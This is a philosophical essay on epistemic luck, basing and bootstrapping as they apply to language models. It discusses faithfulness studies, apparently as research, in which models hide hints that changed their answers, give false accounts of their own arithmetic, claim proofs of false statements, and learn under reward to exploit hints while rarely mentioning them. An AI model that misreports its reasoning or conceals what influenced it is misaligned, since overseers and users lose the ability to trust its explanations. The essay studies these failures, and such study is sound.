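Even an internalist should require more than access to good reasons. In an example of Beddor's, all of the detective Poirot's evidence indicates that the groundskeeper is guilty, but Poirot believes this because a ouija board told him so. Epistemologists say that he has propositional justification, since his evidence supports the belief, but lacks doxastic justification, since he doesn't hold the belief because of that evidence. His belief lacks the basing relation to his good reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think that a justified belief must be based on a reason, though this alone doesn't make it justified. A belief without such a basis can be right by luck, as Poirot's is despite his excellent evidence, since the board could as easily have named the butler.

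Suppose a friend later asks Poirot why he suspects the groundskeeper. Poirot mentions the man's muddy boots and a missing key, and sincerely thinks these are good reasons. Whether his belief is now based on them depends on the account of basing. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes four kinds of account.

| Account | What makes the boots a basis for the belief | Does Poirot qualify? | What a model would need |
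|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | They cause or sustain it in the right way | Only if they have come to sustain it | The reason helps to produce the answer in the right way |
| Doxastic | They seem to him to be a good reason | Yes | Something that amounts to judging the reason good |
| Dispositional | He would tend to revise or drop the belief if he lost this reason | Only if he would no longer rely on the board | It tends to revise the answer when the reason fails |
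| Defence | He would cite them if asked for his reasons | Yes | It cites the reason when asked |

The doxastic and defence accounts make endorsing a reason sufficient. They fit the idea that a belief is justified when the believer can vouch for it, and a chatbot that gives reasons on request easily meets the defence account. But endorsing a reason after forming the belief does little to exclude luck. If the board had named the butler, Poirot might have found something suspicious about the butler and endorsed that reason just as sincerely.

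Causal accounts exclude this kind of rationalisation, but they need a definition of "the right way". If the sight of the boots had startled Poirot into knocking the board's pointer towards the groundskeeper's name, the boots would have caused his belief without being his reason for it. Similarly, suppose a prompt contains a sound argument that Canberra is Australia's capital, but the model outputs "Canberra" only because the prompt repeats the name so often. The argument caused the answer, but a bad argument with the same words would have done so too. Replacing the sound argument with a bad one that uses the same words would help to show whether the answer depends on the reasoning or only on the repeated name.

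Removing a reason is a less certain test of whether a belief is based on it when there are several reasons. In *Basing Is Conjuring*, Neta describes So-Hyun, who recognises a dog as a Chinese Crested just as her friend says that it is one. She has two independent reasons for her belief and might hold it for either or both. Similarly, if a model's training data and a document in its prompt both support an answer, deleting the document may not change the answer, even if the document contributed to it. The dispositional account has a different weakness, since it seems to imply that a model that gave up any answer as soon as a user objected would base its answers on every reason anyone attacked.

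On a causal account, it also matters whether a model writes its reasons before or after its answer. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a discussion of earlier models, suggests that reasoning steps are more likely to determine an answer when the model writes them first. Text written after an answer cannot have caused it, although whatever produced the answer may also have produced the text. The order makes no difference on an endorsement account.

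### Combining reliability with evidence

Hybrid theories require both a reliable process and support from the believer's evidence. Juan Comesaña's version requires the process to be based on some evidence the believer has, which seems to exclude Norman, whose belief pops into his head. Beddor objects that Norman's hunches might come with a ringing in his ears. If the ringing accompanied only true hunches, it would be a perfect indicator of truth, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't count as evidence.

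One could reply that evidence has to do more than indicate the truth. Beddor describes a trainee doctor whose patient has symptoms that only one disease causes. The trainee has never learned of the connection, so the symptoms don't seem to give him support for a diagnosis. A user who looks at the same X-ray as a network may likewise be unable to tell which feature of the image matters. But the user can also have the network's record as evidence, and a belief based on that record could satisfy Comesaña's requirement.

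Hybrid theories need a further condition to account for defeat, because Dina's belief about the sculpture comes from good eyesight and she has some evidence for it. Many therefore require that a person's total evidence support the belief. Beddor doesn't want to add this as a separate condition, since it would leave "evidence" unexplained, and instead sketches two theories that explain evidence in terms of reliability.

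The first is Reasons Reliabilism. A person has a prima facie reason to believe something if they are in a state, such as a visual experience, and a reliable process available to them tends to produce that belief from that state. Conditionally reliable inferences extend these reasons to further beliefs. A belief is justified if it is based on such a reason and the reason is ultimately undefeated. Beddor borrows John Pollock's procedure for deciding whether a reason is ultimately undefeated. Every reason is "in" at level 0. At each later level, a reason is in unless some reason that was in at the previous level defeats it. A reason is ultimately undefeated if it is in at every level from some point on. The results for Dina's three reasons are as follows.

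| Reason | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sculpture looks red | In | Out | In |
| Steph says that the lights are red | In | Out | Out |
| Cora says that Steph means another exhibit | In | In | In |

Her visual experience is ultimately undefeated, so she is justified, which is the result that Goldman's test failed to give.

A learned system could plausibly satisfy this theory. Suppose a language model receives a leaflet stating that two drugs are safe together, then a notice withdrawing the leaflet, and then a correction stating that the notice concerned a different leaflet. The model should answer "safe" after the first document, withdraw the answer after the second, and restore it after the third. It must do this because of what the documents establish, and it must be reliable on such questions. It doesn't need to be conscious or to reflect on its own reliability.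 But the theory is about beliefs, so the model can be justified only if it has them.

On Beddor's second theory, Credal Reliabilism, a degree of confidence is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce accurate ones. A degree of confidence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a truth or to 0 for a falsehood. Beddor brings in evidence through a theorem of Briggs and Pettigrew. For any plan that doesn't revise confidence by conditionalising, the standard rule for updating probabilities, some plan that does is more accurate whatever the world is like. The proof adds together accuracy before and after the new evidence. Beddor acknowledges that if only the final confidence counts, the theorem no longer shows that conditionalising is the most reliable process.

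A network trained on patients' outcomes to predict relapse fits this theory fairly well, because its training rewards accurate probabilities of relapse. A language model's token probabilities fit it less well, because the first stage of training rewards accurate prediction of the next word, and a common misconception may be the most probable continuation of a text.

Since people can't conditionalise perfectly, Beddor suggests that a belief may be justified only if the person used the most reliable process available to them. This standard is hard to apply to a language model that could have searched the web or reasoned for longer. If those options count as available, a quick answer might be unjustified even when such answers are right 99 times in 100. If they don't, the standard depends on how someone configured the model.

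A system could satisfy either theory and still be right by veritic luck. The program that read a smudged 1873 as 1878 used a reliable process, its evidence supported the date it gave, and nothing available to it cast doubt on the page. It could meet every condition of a hybrid theory and still be right only because the smudge happened to correct the clerk's mistake.

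## Whether a system's stated reasons produced its answer

Chatbots nearly always give reasons when asked to explain an answer. Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Both kinds of text are self-justifications, and they may persuade a user that the answer was not lucky even when the reasons they describe played no part in producing it. On a causal account of the basing relation, the answer is not based on such reasons, because they did not help produce it.

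### Bad reasons and idle reasons

A self-justification can have two defects. Its reasons may be bad, because they are false or don't support the answer, or idle, because something else produced the answer. Either defect can occur without the other, so there are four combinations.

| | The reasons produced the answer | The reasons were idle |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | A model finds the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64, and describes doing so. A true answer is not lucky. | A model adds two numbers by one sound method and describes another. Whether a true answer is lucky depends on the method it used. |
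| Bad reasons | A model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. A true answer is lucky. | A model picks a change that speeds up a program, and credits an effect that did not occur. Whether the success is lucky depends on how it picked the change. |

The fraction is the clearest case of luck, because crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 36/64 into 3/4 instead of 9/16. The model's explanation is still faithful, because it correctly reports what produced the answer. An explanation can therefore be faithful even when the reasoning it reports is bad, and it is useful in that case because it lets readers see the mistake.

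The table describes typical cases, but there are exceptions. In Skyrms's defective match case, good reasons produced a true belief that was still lucky. Conversely, a proof may skip a step that the model would have got right on any similar problem. The gap makes the proof bad but doesn't make the answer lucky.

### Right answers with faulty proofs

Bad reasons are easiest to study in mathematics, where experts can check every step. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, under guidelines about which omissions to tolerate. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 per cent of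 them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5 per cent.

For 112 of the problems, which ask for a definite final answer, the judges graded the reasoning only in solutions that got the answer right. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 per cent and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30 per cent. Roughly three in ten of o3's right answers therefore came with a faulty proof, which a test of final answers alone would have missed.

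*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a far larger gap. The table gives percentages, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right final answer | Right answer with sound steps | Right answers that had faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 92 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 87 |
| Grok 3 | 54.5 | 3.5 | 94 |

The right answer to an inequality problem can often be guessed without a proof. Someone looking for the largest constant for which an inequality always holds can try a few convenient values and guess from the pattern. An answer reached that way could easily have been wrong, because the next inequality may have its extreme case at less convenient values. But a strict grader also rejects solutions with one small gap, so rejecting the solutions behind nine in ten right answers doesn't show that all those answers were lucky.

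Newer models do better on harder problems. *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems since run on later models, estimates that GPT-5.4 gives a complete solution in 49 per cent of cases. On the 40 questions that ask for both a proof and a final answer, the model scored 75 per cent on the final answers. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so the difference between them isn't the share of right answers with bad proofs. The correlation between final-answer scores and human graders' scores for the reasoning was 0.51, so a right answer is a fair but far from certain sign of good reasoning.

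The clearest sign of change comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which asks models to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted, for example that a certain kind of finite group exists. Any claimed proof must contain bad reasoning, so nobody has to check the mathematics to know it is wrong. A response gets no points for claiming a proof, one for proving a different statement without saying so, two for acknowledging that the attempt failed, and three for identifying the claim as false. A model that always said it had failed to find a proof would get two thirds of the points.

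When the test first appeared in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved the false statements. On the harder August edition, GPT-6 Astra never did so in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and reported that it could not find a proof in the other 91. On a companion test of final answers, it presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. Other strong models have not improved in the same way. In October, Gemini 4 Argon got 83 per cent of the final answers right but scored only 40 per cent on the false statements, well below what it would have scored by always declining.

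These results don't show how many of Astra's right answers had faulty reasoning, and some of those answers may also have been guesses. But a right answer that the model presents as a guess at least doesn't mislead the reader about its basis. The studies used different problems and graders, so their results can't be compared directly to measure a trend. They do show that bad reasons behind right answers were common in 2025, and that by late 2026 at least one leading model had largely stopped claiming proofs it did not have.

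### Planting a hint

Even a perfect proof may be idle, and reading it more carefully won't show this. Researchers therefore plant an influence that they know about and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the experiment has four steps:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model, and record its answer and its chain of thought.
2. Put the question again with a hint towards a particular wrong option. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, or it might be a tag that looks like part of an answer key.
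3. Count the hint as influential if the model changes its answer to the hinted option.
4. In those cases, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers in which the model acknowledges the hint. Suppose a model answers B without a hint and C when given a professor's opinion as a hint, and its second chain of thought contains only chemistry. The chemistry can't be the whole explanation, because the model answered the same question differently without the professor's opinion.

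Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version of this experiment in 2025. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 per cent of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so detail in an explanation did not indicate that it was faithful.

Young then tested 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did little to predict it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its score in the earlier experiment, but Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for what counted as acknowledgement was broader, and the model may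 have changed. Classifying the same texts a second way raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Faithfulness rates are therefore useful mainly for comparing models or hints within one study.

How often models acknowledged influential hints varied widely with the type of hint. They acknowledged 79.4 per cent of those presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 53.9 per cent of those attributed to a professor. The lowest rate, 35.5 per cent, was for hints that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. This is worrying because, unlike stolen answer keys, expert opinions and earlier answers are ordinary parts of a conversation.

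Users who see only a model's final reply are also less likely to learn that a hint affected it. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

The question of luck arises when a hint is correct, but Young's hints always pointed to a wrong option, so the answers they influenced were false. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Suppose such a model gives the right answer because of a hint and justifies it with a plausible argument. The answer may not be lucky if the hint came from someone who knew the answer, but it is lucky if that person was guessing. The reader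 could see exactly the same argument in both cases.

### Other tests of faithfulness

A hint experiment detects only the influence the researchers planted. A model's stated reasons might include the hint and still misdescribe everything else that went into its answer. Some changed answers may also be due to chance, since a model's output can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary test questions, without planted hints. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one city is north of another, and "yes" again when the cities are swapped, giving a different geographical argument each time. The arguments can't both be right, and the repeated "yes" suggests that something other than geography produced the answers. The study found this kind of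 unfaithful reasoning, and although models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, they were not entirely faithful.

In another test, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably from task to task. If a mistake makes no difference, the written reasoning may not have influenced the answer, but the model may also have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down, in which case the test understates the reasoning's influence.

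One can also build a system whose explanation has to be faithful. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate each question into a short computer program, which an ordinary computer then ran. The answer came entirely from running the program, but the program may still mistranslate the question, and most questions outside mathematics and logic can't be translated this way.

Most of these tests need a chain of thought to examine, but models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute.

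### Two ways to add 36 and 59

A more direct test is to look inside the network. In a 2025 article on their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable property of the input or upcoming output, and worked out which features affected which others.

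The model uses two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One route approximates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other route computes only the last digit, but exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same two routes and no carrying.

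The researchers also changed the features to see whether they affected the model's output. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in many other contexts, including when the model predicts a journal's year of publication in a citation. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature determines the last digit.

They attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills separately. It learned to add because training favoured whatever internal steps gave correct sums, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written. Nothing in that process ensures that its explanations describe the steps it uses to add.

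The answer 95 is not lucky, because the two routes reliably produce correct sums. The explanation describes a valid way to add, carrying the 1, but it is false as an account of what the model did.

Two harder problems show how the same kind of mismatch can hide luck. Both involved the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot directly compute. In one conversation it wrote that it had used a calculator it did not have. The trace showed no sign of any calculation, though the researchers couldn't rule one out because their method misses some of what happens in a network. In the other, the problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out a final answer of 4. The trace showed that Haiku had worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's "calculation" changed to fit it. If the suggestion had been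 correct, the model would have given a true answer and appeared to derive it independently, but the answer would have been only as reliable as the user's own arithmetic.

When the same model was asked for the square root of 0.64, changing the user's suggestion made no difference. The model always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and gave the correct answer. This evidence comes from a few prompts on one model, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. The tracing is still better evidence than the model's own account, because changing a feature shows whether it affects the answer.

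### Right actions with wrong explanations

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* compares a model's explanations with what happened after the model acted on them. Camilo Chacón Sartori had Claude Opus 4.5 improve two kinds of program. In each round, the model received measurements, stated what was limiting the program, chose a change and got the results.

The first task was compiler optimisation, changing how a program is translated into machine instructions so that it runs faster. The model had 12 possible changes and a few indirect measurements, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its cache, a fast memory. The second task was hyperparameter tuning, adjusting the settings used to train a small image classifier. The model had 24 possible changes and direct measurements of the classifier's errors. An action counted as successful if performance improved,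 and an explanation counted as correct if the measurement it concerned changed as predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

Chacón Sartori emphasises the 61-point difference between the two tasks, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 91 points. On one compiler benchmark, the stated reason for the model's proposed change was that it would reduce cache misses. The program ran 1.3 per cent faster at best, but the cache-miss rate stayed at about 22 per cent. In the tuning task, the model correctly identified that a new training method had made the classifier unstable, but the error was even larger after its remedy.

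The two rates also put bounds on how often a right action came with a wrong explanation. If both rates cover the same rounds, this happened in between 31 and 59 per cent of the compiler rounds and at most 10 per cent of the tuning rounds.

Chacón Sartori treats the successes on the compiler task as a form of epistemic luck, because the model's explanations did not identify what made its actions work. He compares them to Gettier cases and, in Sosa's terms, calls them accurate but not apt. But he also suggests that the actions succeeded because the training text contained decades of good advice about compilers, while the explanations failed because the measurements revealed too little. If so, the model's success is apt and only its explanation is defective, as with the chess player who finds the right move through experience and explains it badly.

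Comparing the model's changes with random ones would help to settle this. If random changes improved the programs 72 per cent of the time, the model's choices would deserve no credit. If random changes seldom improved them, the model probably had a real, though badly explained, skill.

The evidence has other limits, most of which Chacón Sartori acknowledges. Two tasks can show that such a reversal is possible but not how common it is. Besides what the model could observe, the tasks differed in other ways, such as the number of options and the quality of the advice available in training. A measurement can also change as predicted for some other reason, or a correct explanation can concern an effect too small to measure, so he allows an error of 10 to 15 points in the explanation rates. In a follow-up that varied how much past feedback the model received, actions on the compiler task succeeded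 on average no more than 33 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the original 72 per cent.

### Whether models can report on themselves

People also give false accounts of their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that healthy adults often explain their choices with plausible reasons that had not affected those choices. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't show that a system lacks all self-knowledge.

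Researchers can check a model's reports about its internal states only if they know what those states are. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the pattern of activity for a particular concept to a model's internal state and asked whether the model detected anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings. The prompt gave no clue to the concept, so this success rate was not a coincidence, but it is far too low for users to rely on the reports.

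Training can improve such reports. In the same year, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices, such as between flats, using randomly selected weights for features like quiet and natural light. The model could then describe those weights fairly accurately, and further training in describing them made it more accurate, even about other decisions. This is a good test because the researchers had set the weights and could check the model's descriptions against them. But weighing the features of a flat is much simpler than diagnosing a patient or proving a theorem.

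A model's correct prediction that it will fail a problem may also reflect how hard the problem is for any model, rather than self-knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports finding no self-knowledge specific to the individual model in tests using mathematics problems, given with and without a worked solution that omits the final answer. This doesn't contradict Lindsey's or Plunkett's results, because predicting success on a problem is a different ability from detecting an internal state.

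Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce faithful explanations. Young reports Chen and colleagues' finding that rewarding a model for correct outcomes increased its faithfulness only modestly, and that the improvement soon levelled off. When they trained models in a setting where using a hint earned the reward, the models learned to use hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. This is to be expected if the reward depends only on the answer, because leaving the hint out of the explanation then doesn't reduce the reward. Wang and colleagues had more success when they trained a model for consistency between its reasoning and its answers.

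### What an explanation can show a reader

An answer can be reliable even if its explanation is false, as with Haiku's sums. Reliability and safety both depend on the process that produced the answer, so a false explanation afterwards doesn't make the answer lucky. Someone who rejected every answer with an unfaithful explanation would therefore reject many sound ones.

But a false explanation cannot show a reader that the answer wasn't lucky. It could do that only if it were less likely to appear when the answer was lucky. Haiku's "calculation" of the cosine would have looked the same whether the user's suggested answer was right or wrong, so it didn't help the reader tell which it was. It could even mislead the reader, who might take it as independent confirmation of a figure the model had adopted from the user.

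The first of two replies is that readers can sometimes check the reasons themselves. Someone who follows a model's explanation of carrying the 1 learns that 36 and 59 make 95, whatever happened inside the model. Their belief isn't lucky, because it rests on their own arithmetic. The same holds for a reader who checks a valid proof, even if the model guessed the theorem before writing the proof. But this works only if the reader can judge every step. If a model cites clinical trial results to justify a diagnosis, a reader who accepts those results without checking them is still relying on the model.

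The other reply is that an explanation can provide statistical evidence if someone has measured how faithful the model usually is. Suppose that an irrelevant cue determines a model's answer in a fifth of cases, and that its explanations never mention a cue that made no difference. Suppose also that its chains of thought mention the cues that did make a difference 87.5 per cent of the time, the average rate in Young's keyword count. A chain of thought that mentions no cue then lowers the probability that one determined the answer from 20 to about 3 per cent. For final replies the rate was 28.6 per cent, so a reply that mentions no cue lowers the probability only to about 15 per cent. The strength of this evidence depends on the measured rate, not on how convincing the explanation is. The rates also come from planted hints and may not hold for influences that nobody has thought to test.

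A system's justification of its own answer would need three properties to show readers that the answer wasn't lucky without their having to check everything independently. Suppose a model tells a nurse that two drugs are safe together because a hospital table lists them as compatible.

- The stated grounds must be true and must support the answer. The table has to list the drugs as compatible, and it has to be a trustworthy table.
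- The grounds must have helped to produce the answer. If the model would have answered "safe" because the nurse seemed to expect it, the table is idle.
- The answer must change when the grounds change. If the table had listed the drugs as dangerous together, the model would have had to answer "dangerous".

The last two do not always go together, as with the model that output "Canberra" only because its prompt repeated the name. Similarly, a model might answer "safe" whenever both drugs appear in a table, regardless of what the table lists about them. Researchers can test for this by editing the entry and asking again. They should also change details that should not affect the answer, such as the nurse's stated opinion, and check that it stays the same.

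These properties exclude a good deal of luck, though not all of it. The program that misread 1873 as 1878 would fail the first, because its stated reason, that the clerk wrote 1878, would be false. But if a model used the brand's record to predict that Pete's match would light, and gave that record as its reason, its explanation could have all three properties even though the prediction was right only by luck.

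## Checking answers: by the system itself and by an independent procedure

Someone who doubts a model's answer, even when the explanation is good, can check the answer itself. The easiest way is to ask the model to review its own work. Epistemologists have debated a similar procedure since 2000, when Jonathan Vogel described a driver who tests her petrol gauge against its own readings.

### Testing a gauge by reading it

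Vogel's driver, Roxanne, believes whatever her gauge indicates. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has no reason to think so. One day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.

She does the same on later days with whatever reading she finds. Eventually she concludes that the gauge is reliable because it has been right every time. Each step seems justified under process reliabilism. Her belief about what the gauge reads is justified because her eyesight is reliable, and her belief about how much petrol is in the tank is justified because the gauge is reliable. The rest is ordinary deduction and induction. She ends up with a justified belief that the gauge is reliable without ever having measured the petrol. Vogel called this bootstrapping and thought that any theory that allows it must be wrong.

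Stricter rules for induction wouldn't solve the problem, as Titelbaum shows in *Tell Me You Love Me*. If Roxanne already knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single reading would let her deduce that it was always right.

The problem of easy knowledge, as Stewart Cohen calls it, affects reliabilism and any other theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Cohen considers the view that if a table looks red to someone, they are justified in believing that it is red, even if they have no reason to think their colour vision is reliable. If the table is red, it is not a white table under red light. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone who has only glanced at the table could therefore deduce that the lighting isn't misleading them. By repeating this with other objects, they could conclude that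 their colour vision is reliable, having used only colour vision to test it.

One can also check a source more directly, by asking it whether it can be trusted. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) imagines Raymond on an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a man whether he is a knight, and the man says yes. A knave would have said the same, and so would a fool half the time. If Raymond trusts the man because of this answer, he makes the same mistake as the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real and believed its reply.

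### What is wrong with bootstrapping

James Van Cleve argues that we should put up with bootstrapping because the alternative is scepticism. If people could learn nothing from a source until they knew it was reliable, they would have to check it with a second source, and check the second with a third, until eventually they had to rely on one they had already used. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston accepted that perception can justify the belief that perception is reliable. But he admitted that this doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust, since a crystal-ball gazer could equally well say that if crystal balls are reliable, their record proves it.

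Barnett takes the opposite view, that people may trust a source only if they already have some justification for thinking it reliable. Roxanne then goes wrong on the first day, when she believes that the tank is full. Anyone who thinks that this belief is justified, but that her conclusion about the gauge is not, has to reject one of the following:

- If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, she is justified in believing that the gauge was right that day.
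- If she is justified in believing this on each of ten days, she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in that time.
- If she is justified in believing that it made no errors, she is justified in believing that it is reliable.

All three are hard to reject. If the first were false, for example, Roxanne could be justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not in believing that the gauge is right. Barnett's own view has to answer Van Cleve's worry about scepticism. Crispin Wright tries to answer it by proposing that people are entitled to trust their basic sources without evidence. Critics reply that this shows only that such trust is sensible in practice, which a sceptic can accept.

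Other philosophers look for a fault in the procedure itself. Titelbaum argues that Roxanne conducts a "no-lose investigation". She starts without justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. She knows in advance that nothing she finds will justify believing that it is unreliable, and that if it is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his real conquests if he has any, and to make up convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear romantic stories either way, so it would be absurd for them to justify him in believing that the jester is a ladies' man.

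Jonathan Weisberg attributes the problem to feedback. The readings alone ("full" on Monday, "half" on Tuesday) do not make it more likely that the gauge is reliable. Roxanne's beliefs about the petrol do, but she inferred them from the readings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. *Epistemic bootstrapping as a failure to use an independent source* (2022) attributes the fault to the lack of an independent source.

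Another proposal is that Roxanne's reasoning fails because it is insensitive, meaning that she would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been unreliable. Alvin Goldman points out that whether someone would reach the same conclusion depends on how the source would have failed. People with randomly unreliable eyesight would notice the many conflicting beliefs it produced, but they might not notice a systematic error. Sensitivity also seems too strict as a condition on all knowledge, because it rules out some ordinary inductive knowledge. Melchior therefore treats it as a condition on checking a source and not on knowing in general. This seems right, because a check is meant to give a different result when something is wrong.

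People who rely on learned systems don't have to settle the whole dispute. Van Cleve's dilemma is serious for perception and memory because nobody can do without them. But Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank, and a model's users can usually compare some of its answers with another source. They can therefore refuse to accept a model's own answers as evidence of its reliability without becoming sceptics about everything else.

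### A model that grades its own answers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions but no answer key, and uses the model's own answers as the key. Under greedy decoding, the model will score 100 per cent, however many of its answers are wrong. This is the same procedure Roxanne uses. If the model samples its answers, the score will measure how often it agrees with itself. Experiments on stability have found that this can expose errors that vary between runs, but not errors that recur every time.

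A model can review its own answer without bootstrapping if the review can reject the answer. Suppose a model guesses that 8,051 is 83 × 97. It can check by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 8,051. If it had guessed 83 × 87, the multiplication would have given 7,221 and exposed the mistake. The same system makes the guess and does the multiplication, but the multiplication doesn't depend on whatever led to the guess. Self-review is close to bootstrapping when the cause of a wrong answer would also make the review pass it, for example when a model misremembers a date and then consults the same memory to confirm it.

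Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and a reviewer passes every right answer. If the reviewer also passes 80 of the 100 wrong answers, 980 answers pass and 91.8 per cent of them are right, compared with 90 per cent without review. If it passes only 10 of the wrong answers, 910 pass and 98.9 per cent of them are right. The benefit of review therefore depends largely on how often the reviewer passes wrong answers. To measure this, someone has to establish which answers are wrong without relying on the reviewer. They should also use the model's own errors, because the reviewer may be much better at spotting mistakes that someone else has inserted.

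Some results favour self-checking. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models could estimate with encouraging accuracy whether their own proposed answers were true, and that they did better after seeing several of their own attempts. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, in which a model abstains when two answers disagree, also helped screen out wrong answers on SimpleQA. Going by the published scores, it kept about 86 per cent of GPT-5's right answers and 32 per cent of its wrong ones. It was less useful for Claude Opus 4.5, keeping about two thirds of the wrong answers.

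Other results are less encouraging. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review and revise its solutions to grade-school mathematics problems without outside feedback, and its accuracy fell. Much stronger models still have trouble judging their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

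These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A short factual question has one answer, and a model that doesn't know it will often give different answers when asked twice. A research report can't be checked this way, and a model that judges its own report may apply the same mistaken standards it used to write it. A reviewer biased towards its own work lets through more of its own errors than its record with other people's errors would suggest.

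### Stated confidence

Most users never ask for a review and see only how confident an answer sounds. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this apparent confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. They asked five models with publicly available parameters 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with an essential detail missing. For example, a question about the chief Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions and guessed at the rest. Of those guesses, 52 per cent were wrong, compared with 39 per cent of the answers to the full questions.

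It was hard to tell from an answer's wording whether it was a guess. Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Wrong answers were hedged only slightly more often when the question was incomplete than when it was complete (27 against 22 per cent), and chance could easily explain the difference. Only 6 per cent of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned what was missing or what the model had assumed. A reader who was given a right answer and a wrong one, and who picked the one that sounded less sure or tossed a coin if they sounded equally sure, would find the wrong one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

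We can also treat hedging as a review that rejects every hedged answer. The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, so this review would pass about 75 per cent of wrong answers and 89 per cent of right ones. Ignoring every hedged answer would raise the share of right answers among those left from about 56 to 60 per cent. If a model were right 90 per cent of the time and hedged at the same rates, that share would rise to only 91.4 per cent.

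Sadi and colleagues used open models with reasoning off or set to the minimum, and 14 of the questions referred to answer options that the models could not see. Other models may hedge more informatively, as GPT-6 Astra did in *Beyond Benchmarks* when it presented its wrong final answers as guesses. How much this helps a reader also depends on how often the model presents right answers as guesses, because calling every answer a guess would also flag every error.

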